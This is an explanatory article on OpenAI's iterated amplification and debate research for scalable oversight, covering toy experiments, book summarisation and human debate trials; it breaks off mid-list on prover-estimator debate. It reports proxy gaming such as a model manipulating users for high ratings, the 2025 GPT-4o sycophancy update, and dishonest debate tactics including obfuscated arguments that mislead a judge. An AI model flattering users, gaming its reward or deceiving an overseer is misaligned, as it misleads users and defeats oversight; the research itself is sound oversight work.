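# Iterated amplification research at OpenAI, 2018–2021

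## The problem and the proposed method

Iterated amplification, also called iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), is a method for training an AI model on tasks that people cannot judge directly. A person answers a hard question by giving smaller parts of it to several copies of the model, and the model then learns to produce the resulting answers on its own. The improved model can give the person better help, so the cycle can repeat. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, proposed the method. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) reported a first experimental test on toy problems, and in 2021 OpenAI applied a simplified form of the method to summarising whole books.

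### Where a training signal comes from

A model learns a task from a training signal, which is any information about which outputs are better or worse. Sometimes a program can compute the signal, for example by applying the rules of Go to determine who won or by checking whether a list is in order. When no program can, a person can often supply it by labelling photographs or judging how well a car drives. Christiano and colleagues aimed at a third group of tasks, which they called "beyond human scale"; their examples include setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. One person cannot do such a task or understand enough of it to judge how well a machine did it. Outcomes may eventually provide a signal, since several years of economic growth give some information about a policy, but a model would learn very slowly if it had to wait years for each signal.

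People supply a training signal in two main ways. In behavioural cloning, they demonstrate the task and the model learns to copy them, which does not work for tasks people cannot do themselves. In the other approach, people only need to recognise good work. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which clip was better. From these choices they trained a reward model, a network that scores behaviour moment by moment. If the scores in two clips add up to R1 and R2, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is e^R1 / (e^R1 + e^R2), and training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit people's choices. A second network then learns by trial and error to earn high scores. About an hour of human feedback was enough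 to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

The contractors still had to be able to recognise a good backflip. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) gives an example of model output that is harder to judge, a summary of an entire sub-field of science. A person would need a huge amount of time and expertise to write such a summary, or to check one.

Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei, Christiano and four co-authors treated it mainly as a problem of the time evaluation takes. Someone could spend a few hours inspecting an office that a robot has cleaned, but nobody can do that for every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022),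 Bowman, Hyun and colleagues emphasized ability, defining the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. The problem remains open, and according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a frontier AI lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

One shortcut is to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually goes along with the real aim. According to Goodhart's law, a maxim from economics, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a cleaning robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans more, so a designer might reward it for using bleach, and the robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues worried about user satisfaction, a proxy closer to commercial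 practice. User satisfaction is easy to measure and a fair guide to long-term benefit, but a model that maximises it may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings.

A milder case of this problem occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The company began withdrawing it three days later, as it recounted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. OpenAI wrote that the changes had weakened its primary signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", in a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. People could catch this within days because flattery is easy to recognise, whereas a flawed plan for a city's trains could score well on a proxy for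 years before anyone noticed.

### The training loop

The proposal starts from a person, H, and a model, X. H and several copies of X working together form a combined system, which Christiano and colleagues write as Amplify^H(X). In their version the system answers questions, and training goes like this:

1. H receives a question, Q, and thinks of a smaller question whose answer would help.
2. A copy of X answers the smaller question. H reads the answer, asks another subquestion, and carries on for a fixed number of rounds.
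3. H uses the subanswers to write an answer, A, to the original question. This is the amplification step, and its purpose is to produce a better answer than one copy of X could give.
4. X trains on the pair (Q, A), so that it learns to give A directly when it meets Q. This is the distillation step.
5. The improved X takes the place of the old copies, and the process starts again.

At first X answers at random and its help is useless, so the only good training data come from questions that H can answer alone. Once X has learned to answer those, H can split slightly harder questions into similar simple ones and get sensible replies from X. X then learns the answers to the harder questions, and the process repeats with harder ones still. Throughout training, H and X together should be a little more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning to match the combined system as it improves.

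Having a person do all this for every training example would take far too much labour. The method therefore adds a second model, H', which learns from records of H's work to predict what H would ask and conclude. H' then generates the data that X trains on in H's place. H still has to do some of the work, because X keeps changing and H' has to learn how H would respond to X's new answers.

If everything works, X ends up approximating an enormous team of copies of H. Suppose H asks five subquestions, and each answer reflects the work of a copy of H who also asked five. With three layers of subquestions below the original question, the final answer reflects the work of 156 copies of H (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). Each round of training splits a question only once and uses X to answer the subquestions. Because X has learned from earlier rounds, training never builds the whole tree of questions.

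Task decomposition means dividing a task into smaller tasks whose answers help a person do or judge the whole. *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the work, uses network security as an illustration. A person who cannot defend a large network alone can still divide the job into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. After many further divisions, the same person can decide whether a single line of a log file is suspicious. The method needs someone who can divide tasks and do very small ones, but it does not need anyone to see the whole. For example, H could ask useful subquestions about a hundred-page design document after reading only parts of it.

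Once trained, X does not have to divide problems the way H does. It may use a faster method that handles the question as a whole. Christiano and colleagues consider this an advantage, because solving an interesting problem in separate pieces is often much less efficient. It makes oversight harder, though, because H can inspect the steps that produced a training answer, but those steps don't show how the trained model reaches its own answers.

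*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version above, in which X copies the combined system's answers, "imitative amplification". For many important applications, the 2018 authors instead expected to train a reward model on the combined system's judgments and then train X to score well on it. With this method, X can learn behaviour that the combined system recognises as good but could not produce. But X is also maximising a learned score, so the proxy problem returns, although the score now reflects a better-informed judge.

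### Comparing two transit systems

The longest worked example in the 2018 paper is a choice between two designs for a city's public transit system. A model could learn to imitate the judgments of human planners, but those may be far from the best possible. It could instead learn from the long-term results of real transit systems, but each new data point takes ten years to collect.

With amplification, H begins by asking copies of X to compare the usefulness and cost of the two designs and to look for risks in each. These questions are still too large, so each is divided again. Usefulness depends on which routes and groups of riders a design serves badly, how many people will travel, and how often the system breaks down. Forecasting ridership means taking present use, correcting it for measurement errors and extending the trend. To estimate construction costs, one copy finds comparable projects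 and another works out how this project differs from them. Eventually the questions are small enough for a person or an early version of X to answer.

The answers then go back up the tree, and H must combine them using value judgments as well as facts. H must decide how to weigh a faster commute for one district against worse service in another, and which risks the city should accept. Some of these judgments arise deep in the tree. Under cost, for example, the paper's outline includes the question of how to trade immediate expenses against distant ones. The answer depends partly on interest rates and partly on how much people care about the future for its own sake.

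The goal of a good transit system is expressed only in the questions H chooses to ask and in how H combines the answers, not in a separate formula. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn these values along with the factual side of the work, so that nobody would have to write down a goal first and then train a powerful model to pursue it. The example outlines how that could happen, but nobody ran it.

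### The comparison with game-playing programs

The loop closely resembles methods used to train programs that play board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced one such method, called expert iteration. A slow "expert" searches through possible continuations of the game to pick strong moves, and a fast "apprentice", a neural network, learns to predict those moves. The apprentice then guides the search towards promising lines, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats. The search corresponds to amplification, and training the network corresponds to distillation.

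In a game, researchers can check both halves of the cycle. Anthony and colleagues trained a network to copy a search at the board game Hex. The network won 87 of 162 games against that search, so no playing strength was lost in copying. A search guided by the network then beat the unguided search in 97% of games.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, works on the same principle. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, scored every finished game by the rules, with −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training reduces (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small term that keeps the network's weights small. The first part makes the network's forecast of the result, v, agree with the actual result, z. The second makes the network's move probabilities, p, resemble those that the search arrived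 at, π. Amplification has a counterpart to the second part but not the first, so if H and the copies of X agree on a bad transit plan, there is no actual result to correct them.

Christiano had compared iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2019), an essay he first posted in October 2017. One reader objected that in Go somebody eventually wins, which keeps the program's estimates from drifting away from reality. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and added that this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

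Christiano still had a reason to give up the outside score. For the tasks he cared about, any score people could write down would be a proxy, and a search that optimized for a simple goal in the real world would optimize for the proxy's flaws too. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* he suggested that a model already roughly aligned with its users' goals could instead "think longer", and might become both more capable and better aligned with those goals.

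### What the method assumes

The method works only if a person coordinating several copies of X does better than one copy alone. Otherwise X can learn nothing from the combined system. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a team of people outperforming its members, and give three reasons why copies of a model should be easier to organise. First, the collaboration can be very inefficient, since X can still learn from ten copies that together do 10% better than one. Second, the copies can work one after another, so the method can handle tasks that are hard to do in parallel. Third, the copies have no careers or competing loyalties, because each is trained only to solve the problem it is given.

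The first two reasons are good, but they show less than they seem to. A 10% gain is enough for one round of training, but the method needs some gain at every level of difficulty. X stops improving at the first level where splitting the question no longer helps. Whether people can keep finding useful splits depends on the tasks and the people, and the authors left a convincing demonstration to later work. Three years later, Wu and colleagues still called it an open question how far natural tasks can be decomposed.

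The third reason also assumes that each step preserves the intended goals. Copies of X have no conflicting interests only if training has produced a model that tries to answer the question. Amplification must not combine well-meaning parts into a system that pursues something else, and distillation must not produce a model that matches the training answers while pursuing a different goal. Ofer, commenting on the essay on AlphaGo Zero, called safe distillation the hardest challenge in the whole approach and noted that the 2018 paper had not focused on it. He also quoted another 2017 post, in which Christiano wrote that there was "a very good chance, perhaps as high as 50%", that the basic strategy could eventually train benign agents as capable as the best of their kind.

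Between 2018 and 2021, OpenAI's researchers gathered several kinds of evidence on these assumptions. They trained models on toy problems and then on whole books to test whether the loop learns at all and whether a model's help lets people give useful feedback, though they could test this only on tasks with a ready-made decomposition. They also ran debates between people, for a related method in which two sides argue before a judge, to test whether people reach the right answer when they see an argument in pieces. Theoretical reasoning could extend to models much stronger than any that existed then.

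## Experiments with trained models: toy problems and whole books

### Five toy problems

The 2018 experiments tested whether the training loop could work without an outside score to correct it. Christiano and colleagues chose five problems that ordinary programs solve easily, so they could check every answer, but they withheld the correct answers from the model being trained. For comparison, they also trained models by supervised learning, giving them the correct answer to every training question.

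A hand-written program, rather than a person, played the role of H and split up each question by a fixed rule. Every question came with a set of facts, such as the links in a network. X read all of them, but the program could only look them up one at a time.

| Problem | Question | How the program divides it | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after the same shuffle of 64 items, repeated up to 63 times? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
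| Sequential assignments | What is the value of one variable in a list of 64 definitions? | Look up its definition, then ask for the values of the variables in it | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group of linked points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps lead from x to y in a network of 64 points? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |
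| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern, such as 0??1?0? | Fill the first blank with 0 and then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |

Permutation powering is the simplest to follow. Write σ for the shuffle and σ^k(x) for the place where item x ends up after k shuffles. For odd numbers of shuffles the program uses the rule σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x))). To find σ^13(x), it takes k = 6:

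1. The program asks X for σ^6(x) and gets an answer, y.
2. It asks X for σ^6(y) and gets z. If both answers are right, z is the item's place after 12 shuffles.
3. It looks up σ(z), which is a single fact, and returns it as the answer.

X then learns to give this answer directly. It can help the program only if it can already answer correctly for six shuffles, which it learns from other questions that the program splits into two lots of three. The program can handle three shuffles without X by looking up three single steps, so the exponents run 13, 6, 3, 1. Without a trained X, following the chain to the bottom would take 13 lookups, the same number as applying the shuffle 13 times. The decomposition is slow, but it produces correct answers that X can use to learn a faster method.

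The program's answer for 13 shuffles is right only if both of X's answers for six shuffles are right. If X got 95% of the six-shuffle answers right and its mistakes were independent, the program would get about 90% right. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern in their training curves, where the combined system was slightly less accurate at each level than X was one level down. The losses in accuracy were small enough that X still learned to answer the deepest questions.

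The shortest-path task has no such simple rule. To find the first point on a route, the program queries X for a guess, then gets a second candidate by querying X again or by picking a random neighbour of the starting point. If both candidates are neighbours of the starting point, it queries X for each one's distance from the destination and keeps the closer one. This comparison is how the combined system improves on X.

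Four processes ran in parallel during training: the program and X answered sample questions together, H' learned to imitate the program, H' and X answered many more questions, and X trained on their answers. To keep training stable, the combined system used an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one. The problems also started small and grew each time X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data, though supervised learning needed the same gradual start.

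X learned all five tasks almost as quickly as the models trained on correct answers. Each question took about twice as much computation, because H' and X had to produce an answer before X could learn from it. But amplification needed far less expert help, using 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for supervised learning. X still trained on a vast number of questions, but H' and X itself produced the answers. Christiano and colleagues expected a similar reduction in expert help on realistic tasks, since dividing a question with X's help can't be harder than solving it alone, although H' might then need to be a high-quality language model.

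So the loop can be stable without an outside score, which had been in doubt. But the program's rules largely took the place of such a score. Two right subanswers guarantee a right answer about the shuffle, and the lookups at the lowest level are always correct. A person comparing transit systems has neither guarantee. Christiano and colleagues wrote that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", or on whether a model could learn to imitate messy real decompositions. They also started with a set of questions that covered every subquestion the program would generate. For a realistic task, someone would have to construct that set.

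OpenAI planned to replace the program with people later. Christiano had hoped to build a prototype with language models around the end of 2018. He called that schedule "about 2.5x too optimistic" in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. People ask questions and explain their judgments in words, and OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) called language "a necessary ingredient" for amplification and debate.

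Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a model on 60,000 human comparisons of summaries (*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, 2019), but it learned mostly to copy whole sentences, which hurried labelers tended to prefer. After working more closely with labelers, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues produced summaries of Reddit posts that people preferred to the posters' own (*Learning to summarize from human feedback*, 2020). Their model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) outperformed one ten times larger that had only learned to copy human examples.

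### Summarising whole books

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* proposed moving next to tasks that people cannot easily evaluate, and suggested giving people tools, possibly other models, to help them judge. Books were the first large test. A labeler can read a Reddit post in a minute, but in the project Wu and colleagues reported in 2021, a labeler needed over 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it. That was more than 50 times as long as one of the smaller tasks into which the researchers divided the work. In the time needed to produce 100,000 labels for those smaller tasks, labelers could have summarised at most 2,000 books.

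The models belonged to the GPT-3 family and could take in 2,048 tokens at once, about 1,500 words (a token is a word or part of one). The training books averaged more than 100,000 words, so a fixed program cut each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13 and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 summaries. Two more rounds usually reduced them to one. The model also received, as context for each text, as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit.

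Training followed the method of Stiennon and colleagues. Labelers first wrote summaries for the model to copy, then compared pairs of its own summaries to train a reward model. Finally, the summariser learned by trial and error to maximise

r − β·log(π / π₀)

where r is the reward model's score for a summary, π is the probability that the current summariser gives to that summary, and π₀ is the probability that it had before this stage. The second term penalises drifting away from the earlier model, and a larger β makes the penalty stronger. The penalty is there because the reward model is itself a proxy, reliable only for summaries like those it has seen. OpenAI had found with Reddit posts that pushing the score too far eventually made the summaries worse.

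Labelers also produced comparisons about three times as fast as demonstrations. On single passages, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations.

Above the level of passages, labelers read the joined summaries instead of the book. Here the project resembles amplification, because the model's earlier work spares a person the reading. But labelers judged each summary only against the text the model had received. If a lower summary contained a false statement, a labeler one level up had to treat it as true and could reward the model for repeating it. Wu and colleagues would have preferred to judge summaries against the original passage and let labelers consult it when summaries looked confused. They gave up the idea because their models could not take in enough text and consulting the passage would have complicated their software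 and the labelers' work.

For the final test, OpenAI used the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, a book review website, none of which had been in the training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the summaries from the best model, which had 175 billion parameters, scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. According to OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021), 6 was about the average for a human summary. With three summaries for each of the 40 books, 5% is only about six summaries. The model's average score was well below the human average.

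Labelers most often complained that the model confused characters and attributed one character's actions to another. Many summaries listed events without conveying what the book was about, and one summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model did better on non-fiction, and all six non-fiction books were among the 11 whose summaries had the highest average ratings.

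On BookSum, an existing collection of books with reference summaries, the large models beat earlier systems on a standard measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with the reference. After learning of better earlier work, OpenAI amended its announcement's claim about NarrativeQA, a test of questions about books and film scripts, to describe the results as competitive.

### Why more training did not help

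Wu and colleagues trained their models in stages. They began with summarising the first 10 to 13 passages of each book, then added the task of combining those summaries. They called this set of tasks the first subtree, and later trained on tasks from the whole tree. The first subtree covers roughly the first 5,000 words of a book. A model trained on it alone never practised on the middle or end of a book, or on the upper levels of the tree, so training on the whole tree should have helped.

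On whole books, the model trained on the first subtree did about as well as the one trained on the full tree, and the last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it. On BookSum, the first-subtree model scored 43.2 points on a measure of word overlap, and the full-tree model scored 41.5. It is useful that a model can learn from the opening of a book and then summarise the rest, though not very surprising, since every task in the tree has the same form. The result is more discouraging for amplification, because labelers relied most on the model's help at the upper levels, and feedback from those levels brought no measurable gain.

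Wu and colleagues offered several explanations. They had barely tuned the settings of the largest models, because each run was expensive. Summaries also got worse towards the top of the tree, and labelers agreed less when the text was incoherent, so the training signal may have been poorest where the project most needed it. Only a third of the tasks in full-tree training were single passages, although passages make up the great majority of the work on a real book. The best full-tree model was indeed somewhat worse on passages but better higher up the tree.

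None of this explains why the last model scored worse at every level. Its starting model and reward model had not deteriorated much on the measures the researchers checked, which suggested that the problem arose in the trial-and-error stage. But the researchers had no good explanation and could not rule out a bug or chance. It is therefore unclear whether feedback at the upper levels is inherently weak or this attempt to use it went wrong.

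There is stronger evidence that errors accumulate. Whole-book summaries scored significantly lower than the summaries produced at any single step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Every later summary could then repeat the mistake. In the shuffling problem, by contrast, the program could look up any fact it needed, and a correct answer never depended on facts outside the question.

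Cutting the text in a better place might have preserved the dance, but other cases are harder. A novel may build up love or resentment through small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, and a mystery may reveal only at the end why an early detail mattered. Wu and colleagues thought a model that learned to choose its own subtasks might ease some of these problems but not all.

### What the project left out of iterated amplification

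Wu and colleagues described their approach as a form of iterated amplification with two changes. A fixed program divided the books, and training began with the passages instead of covering the whole tree from the start. Neither people nor models learned to ask useful subquestions. A labeler who could not tell what a joined set of summaries meant could not ask the model who a character was or send it back to a passage. The 2018 program had at least responded to X's answers, and H' had learned to imitate the program.

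The project also did not distil the whole task into one model that could go straight from a book to its summary. Part of the loop was present, since a single model did the summarising at every level and improved versions of it supplied the inputs for later training. But to summarise a new book, the researchers still had to build the tree and run the model more than 200 times. Distillation would have required a model that could take in a whole book, and Wu and colleagues expected it to save little computation because most of the computation went into summarising the passages.

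OpenAI called the project "the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques". It showed that people can train a model on a task without reading the material the task is about. It could not test whether a person can find a good way to divide a task, or whether one model can learn to do alone what a team of its copies does together.

### Book-length text since 2021

The limit on input length that forced the project to divide books has mostly disappeared. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, used two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with a limit of a million tokens. Even *The Count of Monte Cristo* fitted in one prompt, at close to 600,000 tokens, nearly 300 times the limit of the 2021 models.

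A model may not use all of a book that fits in its context window. Fu and colleagues asked the models to summarise 25 classics, either from the full text or from memory, and had both models judge which summaries were more complete. Summaries from the full text won on average, but those from memory won many of the comparisons for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet*, *The Divine Comedy* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*. Because the judges were models and the prompt rewarded completeness, the scores are little evidence of how these summaries compare with human ones. The results do justify the 2021 decision to test on new books. Wu and colleagues had already noticed the effect of memory when they changed the names in a Harry Potter book and their model still turned "you-know-who" back into Voldemort.

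Some systems still summarise in layers. *BookAsSumQA* (2025) merges summaries of small chunks when a book exceeds a model's limit. *Mindscape-Aware Retrieval Augmented Generation for Improved Long Context Understanding* (2025) summarises the chunks of a story, then summarises those summaries, to help a model find relevant passages. Both use decomposition when a finished model is answering a request.

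Models can now also choose how to decompose a task themselves. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) stored a long text outside the model and let the model write programs to search it, split it and call copies of itself on the pieces. On a test that requires comparing pairs of entries across a text, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 58 with this method.

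It is less clear how much of that improvement comes from the recursion. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) reports that calling copies of the model adds only marginal gains, and that most of the improvement comes from using programs to handle the text. Zhang and colleagues' results only partly support this. On the test with pairs, GPT-5 scored 43.9 with programs but no copies, so programs account for most of the gain. On another test, where the answer depends on nearly every line, programs alone lowered its score from 44 to 36, and adding copies raised it to 56.

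Letting copies call further copies also had mixed effects. It raised GPT-5's score on the pairs from 58 to 76, but it often hurt the open model Qwen3-Coder, whose programming mistakes spread into the deeper calls. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) likewise found that deeper recursion severely degraded performance in two other open models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2.

Recent work has used sources of training signal other than decomposition. Zhang and colleagues trained one small model on 1,000 selected runs of a larger one, and another on a task whose answers a program can check. People did not judge the parts in either case, and iterated amplification was meant to work without checkable answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) addresses tasks that no single expert can verify, and compares its approach with both OpenAI papers. But it is designed for tasks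 that do not divide easily, and its signal comes from specialists in different fields who can say which answers are wrong even when none of them can say which is right.

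## Human debates and arguments on paper

The experiments with trained models all divided the task in a fixed way, so they could not show whether a person who sees only part of a complicated argument can reach the right answer. OpenAI's researchers studied that question through debate, a related training method that people can act out without a model.

### The debate game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) described a game for two AIs and a human judge. Both AIs answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the AIs train by playing against each other many times. After training, a user needs only the opening answer, because a well-trained AI should open with an answer it could defend.

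"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument and never covers beaches, prices or the many other destinations. If both sides play well, the result is evidence about all the arguments they left out. This depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper leaves to be tested by experiment.

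To estimate how much a limited judge could decide, Irving and colleagues borrowed from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the judge with a program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. H can answer only fairly easy questions alone. If an AI proposes solutions and H checks them, together they can handle the class NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check. A debate of two moves can settle any question, q, of the form

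∃a ∀b H(q, a, b)

which means that Alice has a move, a, that convinces H whatever reply, b, Bob makes. Each extra move adds another layer. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must also be wrong, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. For a number with 100 binary digits, about 100 halvings reduce a range of some 10^30 numbers to a single one, and H only has to check whether that one is prime. Bob has to know which half contains the mistake, and he can because the theorem assumes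 that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

The paper's one formal experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels until the judge chose between their answers. The judge alone identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar was credited with a win if any of the nine possible lies would have worked. With four pixels, the judge alone identified 48.2% of the digits, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the images.

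The liar had to commit to one false digit before either debater revealed a pixel. When any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, the honest side won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The debaters also could not lie about the pixels, and they chose which ones to reveal by searching through possible games with full access to the judge. The experiment shows that honest selection of evidence can beat dishonest selection when neither side can fake it. In a verbal debate, however, a liar can make false statements about things the judge never sees.

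### How debate differs from amplification

In amplification, H decides which subquestions to ask, and independent copies of X answer them. In debate, the answers come from a debater defending a side, and an opponent who wants to expose mistakes chooses which claims to challenge. The judge therefore doesn't need to know which part of the argument to examine, which can make debates much shorter. For example, if a person can compare two holiday destinations, a two-move debate is enough to find the best of thousands, because Bob wins by naming a better destination if the first one isn't the best. Amplification would need a tree of comparisons that gets deeper as the list grows.

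The drawback is that debate trains AIs to persuade, and it works only if the opponent can find the flaw in an argument. Irving and colleagues nevertheless considered the two methods closely related. Both use a short interaction to stand in for a huge tree of reasoning, and in theory both can solve any problem in PSPACE. OpenAI could therefore hope to learn about amplification from debates, which need only two debaters and a judge. Elizabeth Barnes, who led OpenAI's tests of debate, said on the podcast AXRP in 2021 that acting out an amplification tree with 30 questions would take 30 people.

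### Debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates with people in every role. The debaters knew a good deal of physics and argued about physics problems. The judges knew much less, so the gap between them resembled the one between a powerful model and its overseer. At first, judges hired online judged poorly, partly because they were inattentive. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

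Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for this work. The researchers played the game, looked for strategies a dishonest debater could use to win, and changed the rules to block those strategies.

| Dishonest tactic | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Giving vague answers and steering away from weak points | Debaters make separate claims and objections, and the next round covers only one of them |
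| Making true claims that are misleading together | Debaters can dispute whether the claims support the answer |
| Raising the same question again so that the debate never ends | A debater pays a little of their score to choose what comes next |
| Overstating how certain a claim is | The score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |
| Changing what a word means partway through | The opponent can cross-examine an earlier copy of the debater |

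The payments work because the debaters know more than the judge about where the mistakes are. An honest debater can pay to pursue a real flaw and earn the payment back by exposing it, while a liar who pays to attack a sound argument finds no flaw to expose. The change in scoring addresses a problem with probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and a liar puts it at 99.99%. If the judge rewarded whoever had given the higher probability to the actual outcome, the liar would win 98% of the time.

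Cross-examination came out of a problem about melting icebergs, one of which contained an air bubble. A debater used "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone in one part of the argument and the ice plus the bubble in another. The judge saw only one part at a time, so could not notice the switch. With AI debaters, the system can save a copy of the debater at the moment it makes a statement. The opponent can later question this copy about what the statement meant, and the copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it cannot pick whichever meaning has become convenient. Since nobody can copy a person, Barnes and Christiano suggested questioning a teammate who had read the debate only up to that statement. In theory, cross-examination extended debate beyond PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long.

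### Obfuscated arguments

None of these changes stopped dishonest debaters from using obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which neither debater can locate the error. The honest debater may know from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

Inspecting the steps of an argument one at a time doesn't help a judge much. Suppose, for example, that an argument has 100 independent steps, each 99% likely to hold. The chance that all of them hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the argument probably fails, even though a judge who examines any one step sees a claim that is almost certainly true.

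Barnes and Christiano give a simple recipe for such arguments. To defend a false claim, F, a debater picks a statement, A, that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Exactly one of these is false, but the debater doesn't know which. The debater can split each claim again in a similar way, and after seven rounds only one of the 128 claims is false.

Barnes and Christiano's example from cryptography uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes. Standard tests show that it has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factor below some number and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to factor RSA-2048 to know which. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this particular trick to succeed, because a judge could learn that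 finding factors is much harder than checking the proof that a test works.

Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Honest arguments could also be long and depend on many steps, so a judge who rejected every long argument would reject honest ones too. Two honest arguments already contained around 30 claims each when they were less than half written, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favour the honest side.

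Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct a convincing obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying. They wrote some of these arguments and judged informally that they would work, but did not measure how often they won. Barnes told Filan that the team had not robustly shown the problem by experiment. The logic of the method is clear, but it is still unknown how often AI debaters could use it successfully on real questions.

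The problem also undermines the promise from complexity theory, because real debaters have limited computing power. If they can solve only problems that take polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions that a debater could support with a complete written argument, which a checker could verify with some random sampling. Debate would still help people with arguments too long for them to read, but not with arguments too long even for the AI.

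Barnes and Christiano thought this might limit amplification as well. A reply under their post explains that a decomposition can include questions the model doesn't know how to answer. H has no motive to hide a mistake but could choose such a decomposition by accident, and the resulting answer might look just like one from a good decomposition. Telling them apart could require unpacking the whole tree, which amplification is supposed to make unnecessary. The toy problems of 2018 avoided this because their rules produced only questions X could learn to answer.

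### Prover-estimator debate

One way to avoid obfuscation is to make the debaters write out the full argument, as in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). An honest debater can then win with a limited amount of computation, but the method gives up the short path through a large tree that made debate attractive. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the tree and gave the two sides different jobs:

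1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely the answer is to be true.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities for them.
3. The prover says whether the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right. The prover gains points if the new probabilities show an error in that direction, and loses points if they show the opposite.
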